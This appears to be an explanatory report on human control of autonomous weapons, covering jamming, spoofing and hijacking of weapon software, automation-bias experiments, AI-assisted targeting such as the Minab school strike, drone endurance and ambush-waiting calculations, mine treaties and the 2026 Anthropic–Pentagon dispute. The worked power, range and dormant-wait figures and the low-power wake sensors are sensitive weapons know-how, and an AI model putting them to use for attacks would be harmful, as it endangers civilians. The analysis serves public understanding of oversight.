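An enemy can also broadcast imitation satellite-navigation signals, which make the drone calculate the wrong position. This undermines the coded boundary, one of the safeguards that planners set before launch. The software will still enforce the boundary, but it will use the false position instead of the drone's real one.

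Armies have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses the link to its operator. If it is set to break off, anyone with a jammer can stop the attack, while jamming achieves much less if it is set to carry on. Vignard notes that some people use this to argue for more autonomy, since weapons that do not need a link are harder to disable.

The argument leads only gradually to drones that choose their own targets. The smallest change is last-mile autonomy, which takes away only the pilot's power to stop the attack in its last seconds. It fails if the target drives behind a wall, so the next step is software that looks for the target again, but may select a similar vehicle by mistake. The step after that is a drone that searches from the start, because jamming may cut the link before the pilot has found a target. Each change addresses a battlefield problem, and an army could make all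 of them without deciding that it wanted an autonomous weapon. One alternative, which both armies in Ukraine also use, is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, but it adds weight and limits the drone's range.

### Takeover through software

An enemy who gets into a weapon's software may be able to redirect the weapon as well as cut the link. Vignard describes a hypothetical scenario in which somebody turns an autonomous weapon against civilians or the army that launched it. The scenario relies on a real weakness. After a review of American weapon systems in 2014, Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded that nearly all the systems tested had significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

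The attacker needs a flaw in the code and a way to reach it. That way may be the radio link, a component from a civilian supplier, or the data used to train the weapon's software. The attacker can plant hostile code long before a war and leave it until it is useful. Engineers often take a long time to find flaws. One called Heartbleed was in many computer systems for almost two and a half years before anyone discovered it.

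Autonomy makes this worse. Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, so one flaw can affect all of them, whereas a bribed or confused pilot affects one aircraft. A weapon that waits in the field for a long time also gives an enemy more time to find a way into its systems. Vignard also asks how the owners of a weapon that is out of contact would learn that something was wrong, and whether they could repair its software.

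Removing the radio closes one route for an attacker, but it also leaves the supervisor unable to order the weapon to stop. If the radio stays, the channel for that order has to be secure enough that only authorized people can use it. Vignard doubts that any system can be completely secure, so a link meant for human control always carries some risk that an unauthorized person will use it.

### Automation bias

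Even with enough time and a good communications link, a supervisor may accept whatever the machine proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It produces errors of commission, when people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they would do better to follow.

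More reliable machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because a supervisor who has checked 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

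The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, so the Patriot crew thought they were under attack. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse, because it meant that crews trusted the machine unless someone decided not to.

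But supervisors can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling people to distrust the machine would not have helped the crew, although it would have helped in 2003.

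Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, they then received advice, which might be right or wrong, and could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

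People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of a change rose from 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25% among those in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

These figures measure reliance on the adviser, whether its advice was right or wrong, so they do not show how often people were misled. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so taking advice was not obviously a mistake for them.

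The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring the bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and the public in 9.0%. These rates include the roughly half of trials in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model, that the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

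The result therefore gives some support to defenders of human supervision who say that training works, although 8% is still a lot when the decision is whether to fire. The support is also limited because the study cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who gets into West Point. The cadets were better at the task too, with 77% of practice rounds correct against 52%, but their advantage remained after the researchers allowed for this difference.

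The cadets also took the adviser's stated reliability into account. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. This is a modest argument for displays that show more clearly how reliable a system is under current conditions, at least for people who have learned to use that information. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, and that designs that make people verify the output themselves work best.

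Both experiments differ from target approval in an important way, because participants gave their own answer before hearing the advice. An officer who approves AI-proposed targets usually starts from the machine's answer and has no independent judgment to defend. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the design also could not measure errors of omission. Such errors seem to have mattered most in the worst known case.

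### Approving every strike

Some governments and companies treat human approval of every strike as proof of human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may make such oversight more formal than meaningful. Approval is only formal if the person giving it has no realistic chance of finding a mistake. The software in the following cases only recommends targets, but the cases show how much protection human approval provides.

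According to Kahn and colleagues, Israel has used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said that officers had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender proposed. In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. The public evidence does not settle how long officers had. Kahn and colleagues also think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold, and the officers who approved individual targets were working within an error rate that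 somebody else had chosen.

There is more evidence from the Iran war of 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. Brennan counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quotes a spokesman for the command as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

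A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone spent on each. The average depends on the number of reviewers:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 / targets per day

One reviewer on duty around the clock would have about a minute and a half per target, and 20 would have 29 minutes. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a figure from the think tank CSIS of 300 to 500 targets a day for the later pace, which would give 20 reviewers between 58 and 96 minutes per target. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that approval was nominal. However, Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

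The stronger evidence concerns an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, which two Tomahawk missiles hit on the first day of the war. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports count 123 children. The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as one. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

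The following account comes from officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven had helped shorten much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

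As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. No published account shows that Maven malfunctioned or that AI decided to attack the school. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

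If the officials' account is right, Minab was an error of omission. People could have rejected the target, but they took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked it. More time would have helped only if they had spent it looking at recent images rather than at the same database entry. Having a person approve every strike is therefore a weak form of control unless that person has information from outside the system that proposes the target.

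Palantir responded by improving Maven's display with tools that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. They would probably have helped at Minab if they had access to the 2019 report or recent images. But they also give staff another reason to treat the absence of a flag as clearance, which is how the mistake happened. Showing the date of the latest image beside each target and requiring the reviewer to open that image would reduce that risk.

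Commanders could also limit the number of approvals per hour. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, one reviewer can approve two targets an hour, and 20 reviewers can approve 960 in a day of continuous work. A commander who wants more would have to assign more reviewers or wait. This runs against the purpose of systems like Maven. Before the war, an American army corps had used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. Reviewers could also use the 30 minutes badly, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to raise the limit. Outsiders could audit the limit, though, because that needs only a record of who approved what and when.

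Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Without checks after a strike, an army cannot know whether its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes or merely approve them. The little outside evidence available gives no reason to assume that they catch them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

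## How energy limits the time and area of an attack

A drone that has lost its link to the operator keeps going until it hits something or runs out of energy. If nobody can recall it, the battery or fuel tank may be the only limit on the attack. People choose that limit before launch and can calculate it fairly well.

### Endurance and reach

A weapon's endurance is how long it can operate, and its reach is how far it can travel in that time:

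endurance = usable energy / power

reach = speed × endurance

Take an illustrative quadcopter that weighs 3 kg with its warhead and has four 10-inch rotors and 128 watt-hours (Wh) of usable energy. To hover, it has to push air downwards hard enough to hold up its own weight. The least power that can do this is

ideal hover power = (*mg*)^1.5 / √(2*ρA*)

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), *ρ* is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³) and *A* is the total area the rotors sweep, here 0.203 m². The result is about 227 watts. Real rotors waste some of their power, and at 60% efficiency the drone needs about 378 watts. Its battery then lasts 128 / 378 = 0.34 hours, or 20 minutes. If it can fly at 20 metres per second on the same power, it reaches about 24 km. It could therefore strike anywhere in a circle of some 1,870 square kilometres, which is larger than Greater London.

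These assumptions are generous. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) presents a pen-and-paper method for such estimates, based on simulated flights and bench tests of 44 combinations of motor and propeller. The method assumes that the motors lose another quarter of the energy, which would cut the example's hovering time to 15 minutes, and it also allows for the drag of the body. With a body area of 400 square centimetres, the formulas give a reach of about 11 km and a circle of roughly 400 square kilometres.

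With either set of numbers, energy tightly limits how long the attack can last but only loosely limits the area it can cover. No change to the example's numbers will keep this drone in the air for a day. The area grows with the square of the drone's reach, so 30% more endurance gives 69% more area.

The drone can search only a small part of that area. If its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, a 24 km flight searches less than 5 square kilometres, under 0.3% of the ground within reach. Energy limits how much ground the drone can search, but somebody still has to decide where it searches.

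Wind makes the boundary less certain. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, the circle stays the same size but shifts about 12 km downwind over a 20-minute flight. If the wind changes during the day, a village that was out of reach in the morning may be within reach by the afternoon.

Flight time grows less than in proportion to battery size, because the drone has to lift the battery. Lithium-polymer batteries hold about 240 Wh per kilogram, according to *Design Automation and Optimization Methodology for Electric Multicopter UAVs* (2019), so the example's battery weighs about half a kilogram. *Flying batteries* (2019) shows that hovering time peaks when the battery makes up two-thirds of the total mass. Beyond that, the power needed to carry more battery rises faster than the energy it holds. The example drone would reach this peak with a 4.9 kg battery, more than nine times as heavy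 as the original, and would fly for about 48 minutes, though its motors probably couldn't lift that much. Recharging or swapping the battery lets the drone fly again, but a person or machine has to do it.

But replacing the pilot with an onboard computer barely reduces flight time. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza note that a small AI computer, the Nvidia Jetson TX2, uses less than 10 watts, while their 752-gram research drone needs 130 watts to hover. An extra 10 watts would shorten the example's flight by about half a minute.

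### Endurance by class

Petrol holds roughly fifty times as much energy per kilogram as these batteries, though a small engine wastes most of it as heat. *Towards Long-endurance Flight* (2017) describes a petrol-engined quadcopter that uses 1.3 kilowatts with its rotors at their steepest pitch, and discusses a 2.5-litre tank. If the engine turned a fifth of the fuel's energy into motion and the transmission lost a fifth of that, a full tank would last about 2.7 hours at this power. Wings need much less power than rotors, which helps explain Harpy's much longer flights.

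An aircraft that collects sunlight can stay up much longer. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* reports that its solar aircraft flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes, from Kenya to Australia, before the flight ended on 28 April 2025. Zephyr is a very light communications aircraft and carries no weapon, so the record is better evidence about flight than about attack. Carrying a heavy warhead would take more power than its panels were built to supply.

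As long as the power stays on, energy doesn't limit how long a sentry gun wired to the mains can operate, but the gun can only hit what is within its range. A mine with a pressure plate uses no energy while armed and attacks only what touches it.

| Weapon or aircraft | Time on one supply of energy | Where it can attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six commercial battery drones | 18 to 46 minutes, by their makers' figures | Within about 5 to 32 km, as Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza estimate |
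| Petrol-engined research quadcopter | About 2.7 hours, on the assumptions above | Unarmed |
| Harpy loitering munition | Up to 9 hours, according to Borsari | An area that the operator sets in advance |
| Zephyr solar aircraft | 67 days | Unarmed, but able to cross continents |
| Sentry gun on mains power | No limit while the power lasts | Within range of the gun |
| Pressure or contact mine | Years, until it corrodes or somebody clears it | The spot where it lies |

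The gun and the mine have the longest endurance in this table, and both stay where people put them. Drones that land and wait for a target are a partial exception to this pattern.

### Why waiting needs so little energy

A hovering drone spends nearly all its energy on holding itself up. Once it lands, the ground does that for nothing, and only the electronics still need power. DroneXL's *Russian solar powered ambush drones* (2025), which summarises a *Forbes* report, gives figures for the small racing quadcopters that both armies in Ukraine use as weapons. They draw more than 100 watts in flight, 5 watts on the ground with the camera on, and as little as 7 Wh a day when dormant. Applied to the illustrative quadcopter, those ground figures give:

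| What the drone is doing | Power | How long 128 Wh lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hovering | 378 W | 20 minutes |
| Waiting with the camera on | 5 W | 26 hours |
| Waiting dormant | 0.3 W | 18 days |

A drone waiting in ambush also needs energy to reach the site and to attack. Suppose it flies for 5 minutes to a roadside 6 km away and keeps enough charge for another 5 minutes of flight. The two flights use 63 Wh, which leaves 65 Wh for the wait, enough for 13 hours with the camera on or 9 days dormant. From where it landed, the drone can strike anything within about 6 km, an area of about 113 square kilometres. Landing reduces the area it can attack by more than nine-tenths but extends the time in which it can attack from minutes to days.

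Field reports suggest shorter waits, but still much longer than a flight. Ukrinform's *'Wait-mode drones' can remain dangerous for more than one day* reports performance figures that Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian government adviser, published for Russian waiting drones. With the video transmitter off, a drone could still take off after 17 hours with a 2 kg payload and fly for 5 minutes. With only the radio receiver on, it could fly for 13 minutes. Beskrestnov concluded that such drones can stay dangerous for more than 24 hours on a standard battery.

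Claims from the industry go further. Khomenko, in *What Are Russia's "Sleeper Drones"*, cites the Russian developer Dmitry Kuzyakin, who says his drones can stay on standby for up to a month in summer and about a week in winter. In *Waiting drones*, an analyst at the drone maker RSI Europe puts the theoretical limit at a week but says operators usually need only four to eight hours. Both have products to promote, but the analyst's figure of four to eight hours is more useful because it describes what soldiers ask for.

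Solar panels could remove the limit on how long a drone can wait. They cannot keep it in the air, as Beskrestnov points out in Khrystoforov's *Russian FPV drones with solar panels spotted on front line* (2025). The illustrative quadcopter would need about 75 five-watt panels just to hover. But DroneXL estimates that one such panel, which costs less than $50, produces 15 to 45 Wh a day, at least twice what a dormant drone needs. Small Wars Journal's *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines* (2025) carries a *New Scientist* report that such drones can "lurk indefinitely". That may be premature, because an analyst quoted by DroneXL thinks the panel on a drone found near Kherson probably powered only the camera and video transmitter and did not charge the battery.

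Most of these drones aren't autonomous weapons. In the ambushes Khomenko describes, an operator watches a video feed over a fibre-optic cable and activates the drone when a target appears. Khomenko gives a typical cable length of 5 to 10 km, while Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports Ukrainian models with a range of up to 30 km.

Without an operator, the drone needs a sensor that can detect a target while using very little power. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in 2015 to build such sensors. DARPA's *N-ZERO Envisions “Asleep-yet-Aware” Electronics that Could Revolutionize Remote Wireless Sensors* (2015) explains that existing military sensors drained their batteries in weeks or months, mostly by processing irrelevant signals. DARPA wanted a sensor that uses less than 10 nanowatts (billionths of a watt)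 until the right signal wakes it.

By 2018 the programme was close to that. *N-ZERO* (Olsson 2018), a presentation by the programme's manager, lists an acoustic sensor that detected a vehicle 10 metres away, against city noise, on 20 nanowatts of standby power. A small button cell would in theory last 20 minutes at 100 milliwatts and 340 years at 10 nanowatts, though in practice the battery would fail long before then. Olsson told the military-electronics association AFCEA that a battery loses about 10 nanowatts by itself in storage, so lowering the sensor's consumption much further adds nothing. At that point the battery's own ageing limits how long the sensor can wait. The programme's target was ten years.

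The same presentation describes a chip from the University of Michigan that tells cars, trucks and generators apart by sound, using about 10 nanowatts. It recognised trucks in about 96% of cases and mistook a car for a truck in less than 1%. Its designers suggested that it could wake a more powerful computer for a closer analysis. DARPA developed this technology for sensors, but a weapon could use the same arrangement, with a tiny circuit that listens for years and a more powerful computer that runs for a few seconds. The chip's "truck" category covers both military and civilian trucks, so a weapon that wakes for trucks would depend on the second computer to tell them apart.

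### Mines that have to expire

A drifting sea mine goes wherever the current takes it and may stay dangerous for too long. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 addressed this problem by requiring unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

The convention does not specify how the mine should become harmless. Either a battery that runs down or a valve that lets in water and sinks the mine would satisfy it. Under the convention's other rules, anchored mines only have to become harmless once they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. For anchored mines still in place, governments promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time" and to warn shipping once nobody was watching the area.

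The convention was weak as binding law. It applied only if every country in the war had joined, and a law article titled *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The article also notes that the rules cover only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. It still credits the convention with influencing the customary law on sea mines.

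*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, contains the CCW's rules on land mines. It defines "self-deactivating" as making a munition inoperable through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component, for example, a battery". A United Nations document with a later CCW draft on cluster munitions repeats the definition word for word. Amended Protocol II entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' status list, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

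Its technical annex sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivation feature as a back-up, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of them and all are activated:

| Time since the army laid the mines | Most that the limits allow |
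| --- | --- |
| 30 days | 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves |
| 120 days | 10 that still work as mines |

If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up must disable at least 990 of the 1,000 remaining mines, a failure rate of at most 1%. If only 500 mines remain, the back-up may fail in up to 2% of them. Up to 1,000 live mines can remain in the ground after the first month, and people can still step on them. A mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and the protocol requires the parties to clear minefields after hostilities end.

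Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless the army puts them in a marked and fenced area, has military personnel monitor it, and clears the mines before leaving. The protocol therefore accepts either people who keep civilians out or a mechanism that ends the danger by itself. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and no percentages apply.

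These rules fit waiting drones poorly. The protocol defines a mine as a munition meant to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that an operator wakes falls outside that definition. One that wakes at the sound of a truck and flies into it comes closer, but a government could argue that mines do not move. Even if the drone counted as an anti-vehicle mine, only the weaker rule would apply. A drone that recharges its battery with a solar panel would also fail the definition of self-deactivation, because the battery would not stay exhausted.

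### Whether running out of energy is human control

Someone who fits a drone with a 20-minute battery has made a decision about the attack. Scherer would call this direction, since it sets the terms of the operation in advance. Unlike most other safeguards, the battery's energy limit can't be raised by an enemy who jams the link, broadcasts false satellite signals or rewrites the drone's software. Hostile software could still make the drone land and wait, though, which would extend the time limit from minutes to days.

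A smaller battery reduces the number of vehicles a drone can pass, but it doesn't change how the drone chooses a target. If the drone searches the same mix of traffic, the first vehicle it attacks is just as likely to be civilian.

The battery also cannot respond to changes on the ground. A bus at 50 km/h covers about 17 km in 20 minutes, so people who were far from the target at launch can be beside it at impact. The battery drains at the same rate whether the drone is approaching a tank or a clinic. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the battery running out may be traceable to the person who chose it, but it cannot track, or respond to, the reasons for holding off.

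Engineers usually design a battery to last *at least* a certain time, but control requires that it last *at most* a certain time. If, as Kuzyakin's figures suggest, the same drone can wait for a week in winter and a month in summer, a commander who needs it to work for a week in January has to accept one that could stay live for a month in July. The protocol deals with this by setting maximum times and failure rates for the mine itself, and an army would need similar tests before it could rely on a drone's battery as a safeguard.

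A drone can also remain dangerous after it can no longer fly, because a battery too low for takeoff may still have enough charge to fire the detonator. Khomenko reports Russian claims that sleeper drones carry a circuit that sets off the explosive if somebody cuts the cable or opens the casing. Amended Protocol II bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-tampering device designed so that it can still work after the mine no longer can, but that ban does not cover these drones if they are not mines.

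A short battery life contributes to human control if control means that people can anticipate and limit an attack's effects without steering the weapon. It limits how long the planners' information has to stay accurate. A commander may be able to judge who will be using a road in the next twenty minutes, but nobody can predict who will be using it nine days or ten years later. If control instead means being able to intervene during the attack, the weapon's running out of energy does not contribute to it.

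The two treaties suggest that exhaustion is more a substitute for control than a form of it. The Hague Convention's one-hour limit starts when control ends. Amended Protocol II defines remote control separately, as "control by commands from a distance", and does not require self-deactivation if soldiers guard the minefield.

An army could use battery exhaustion as a safeguard by giving the detonator its own small, non-rechargeable battery that lasts only slightly longer than the planned flight. If the detonator cannot fire without power, a drone that came down unexploded would be harmless within an hour, as the 1907 convention required of drifting mines. This would protect anyone who finds the wreck, but not people in a car that the drone misidentifies as a tank during its flight.

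## Who moves, rearms and repairs autonomous weapons

A drone that explodes on its target needs a replacement before the next attack, and one that returns needs a fresh battery. People still do most of this work and could refuse, which suggests that they control autonomous weapons even when software chooses the targets.

### From the factory to the next attack

Between the factory and a second attack, a weapon passes through up to seven stages:

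| Stage | What people do | What machines can take over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | Assemble and test the weapon, make the explosive | Much of the assembly |
| Transport | Drive it to the launch point | The last few kilometres, or a flight aboard a larger drone |
| Arming | Fit the warhead and detonator | Little, though a crew can do this long before launch |
| Launch | Set it up, switch it on and release it | All of it, if a box or truck opens by remote command |
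| Recovery | Retrieve a weapon that comes back | Landing |
| Recharging or refuelling | Swap the battery or pump fuel | Charging docks, or hoses that connect by themselves |
| Repair | Find the fault and change the part | Detecting the fault, or switching to a spare system |

A drone that destroys itself in the attack skips the last three stages, but it needs the first four again for every strike.

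The number of people involved varies greatly with the weapon. Two men, a pilot and a navigator, flew the Bumblebee quadcopter that hit the warehouse near Borysivka. If a driver and a technician supported them, software that finds its own targets could replace half the team.

Large aircraft need far more support. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that one Predator needs 55 people, of whom only a pilot and a sensor operator are at the controls at any moment. If software replaced the pilots and sensor operators on three shifts, six people in all, 49 would remain. Software could also do some of the analysts' work, as Maven does, but it could not do the mechanics' work.

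### Machines that supply other machines

Ukraine automated the drone launch in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. The drones lay in wooden cabins on trucks, under roofs that opened by remote command. President Volodymyr Zelensky said afterwards that Ukraine had used 117 drones, with a corresponding number of operators, and had prepared the attack for more than a year and a half. The automatic roofs therefore saved very little labour, and mainly meant that nobody had to stand beside the trucks at launch.

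In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced a carrier drone that transports two small attack drones up to 300 km and releases them. The carrier can fly home for reuse if the target is within about 100 km. A ground crew still has to attach the next pair and prepare the carrier for another flight.

Ukrainian brigades use small wheeled and tracked robots to bring ammunition, food and batteries to the front and to carry wounded soldiers back. The robots replace drivers on the last few kilometres, where enemy drones attack moving targets. Soldiers load and unload the robots, and an operator usually steers them from a shelter. If a robot hits a mine or gets stuck in mud, soldiers usually have to recover it themselves or abandon it.

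Ships could go longest without people on board. DARPA designed *Defiant*, a 55-metre demonstration ship christened in August 2025, never to carry a crew, so it has no living quarters. It was built to run for months without maintenance, with spare capacity to keep it sailing after parts fail. It still has to visit a port eventually, where people repair it. DARPA has also worked with the US Navy on refuelling such ships at sea with nobody on the receiving deck. A decade earlier, the Navy's experimental X-47B aircraft refuelled in flight without a pilot steering it, though a human crew flew the tanker.

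AI is also entering supply planning. It can help organise weapons maintenance and supply lines, according to a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law institute, cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026).

None of these systems covers the whole chain of moving, rearming and repairing autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes the *New York Times* as writing that autonomous weapons with "sustained endurance" and the ability to pursue many kinds of target "have yet to appear".

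### The supply argument

The case for human control through supply has four steps:

1. Every physical weapon needs energy and transport.
2. People provide them.
3. Those people can withhold them.
4. So people keep control of the weapon.

The supply argument resembles General Breedlove's argument that no weapon is truly autonomous. But his argument concerns what people do before launch, while the supply argument is that people have a further chance to step in each time the weapon needs to be moved, rearmed or repaired.

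Every weapon needs energy and transport, but people may provide both long before the attack. A pressure mine needs a truck to deliver it once and no energy afterwards. A solar panel can keep a waiting drone charged after its crew has left. Anyone trying to cut off either weapon would have to find it first.

People still largely provide the energy and transport for autonomous weapons, although automation is making this less true. Automation also lets people do their work earlier. For example, by the morning of the attack on the Russian air bases, people had already brought the drones everything they needed.

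Withholding supplies is hard, partly because suppliers often don't know what they are supplying. According to Russian press accounts, the truck drivers in that attack thought they were delivering wooden cabins. In April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, arguing that harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) describes their letter. Google signed the deal anyway. A soldier at the launch point knows more, but can be imprisoned for refusing an order, and the commander can assign somebody else.

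Armies also keep stocks and buy from several suppliers. If one supplier stops delivering, the time before a shortage is

days until shortage = stock / (daily use − daily deliveries from others)

An army that has 6,000 drones in store and uses 200 a day would run out in 30 days if its only supplier refused to deliver more. If other factories delivered 150 a day, the stock would last 120 days, and if they delivered 200 a day, the refusal would never cause a shortage. A supplier therefore has real power only if it is hard to replace and the army has few drones in store.

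Even a successful refusal affects only later missions. Suppose a truck releases 40 drones over several districts like the one in the earlier example, where slightly more than half of the vehicles the software flagged were civilian. If each drone attacks its first match, they will hit about 20 civilian vehicles. The driver can refuse to bring another load but cannot recall this one. A single mission can do great harm without resupply. At Minab, two conventional missiles killed more than a hundred people.

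### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic knew that its AI model, Claude, might be used in autonomous weapons, and refused to permit it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

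Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons shortly before the Pentagon's deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons need do not exist today. But he thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. According to Transformer, Anthropic had also entered a pitch for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled drone swarms.

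The Pentagon's main objection was to a company having any say in military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon was demanding permission for something it had no plans to do. The demand makes more sense as an attempt to avoid setting a precedent, because a company that can forbid one lawful use can forbid others later.

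Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious problem in combat. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to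 phase them out, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

On the same day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached an agreement to provide its models for classified work, which it announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. It wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Michael told CNBC that after one partner proved unwilling to work on the Pentagon's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers".

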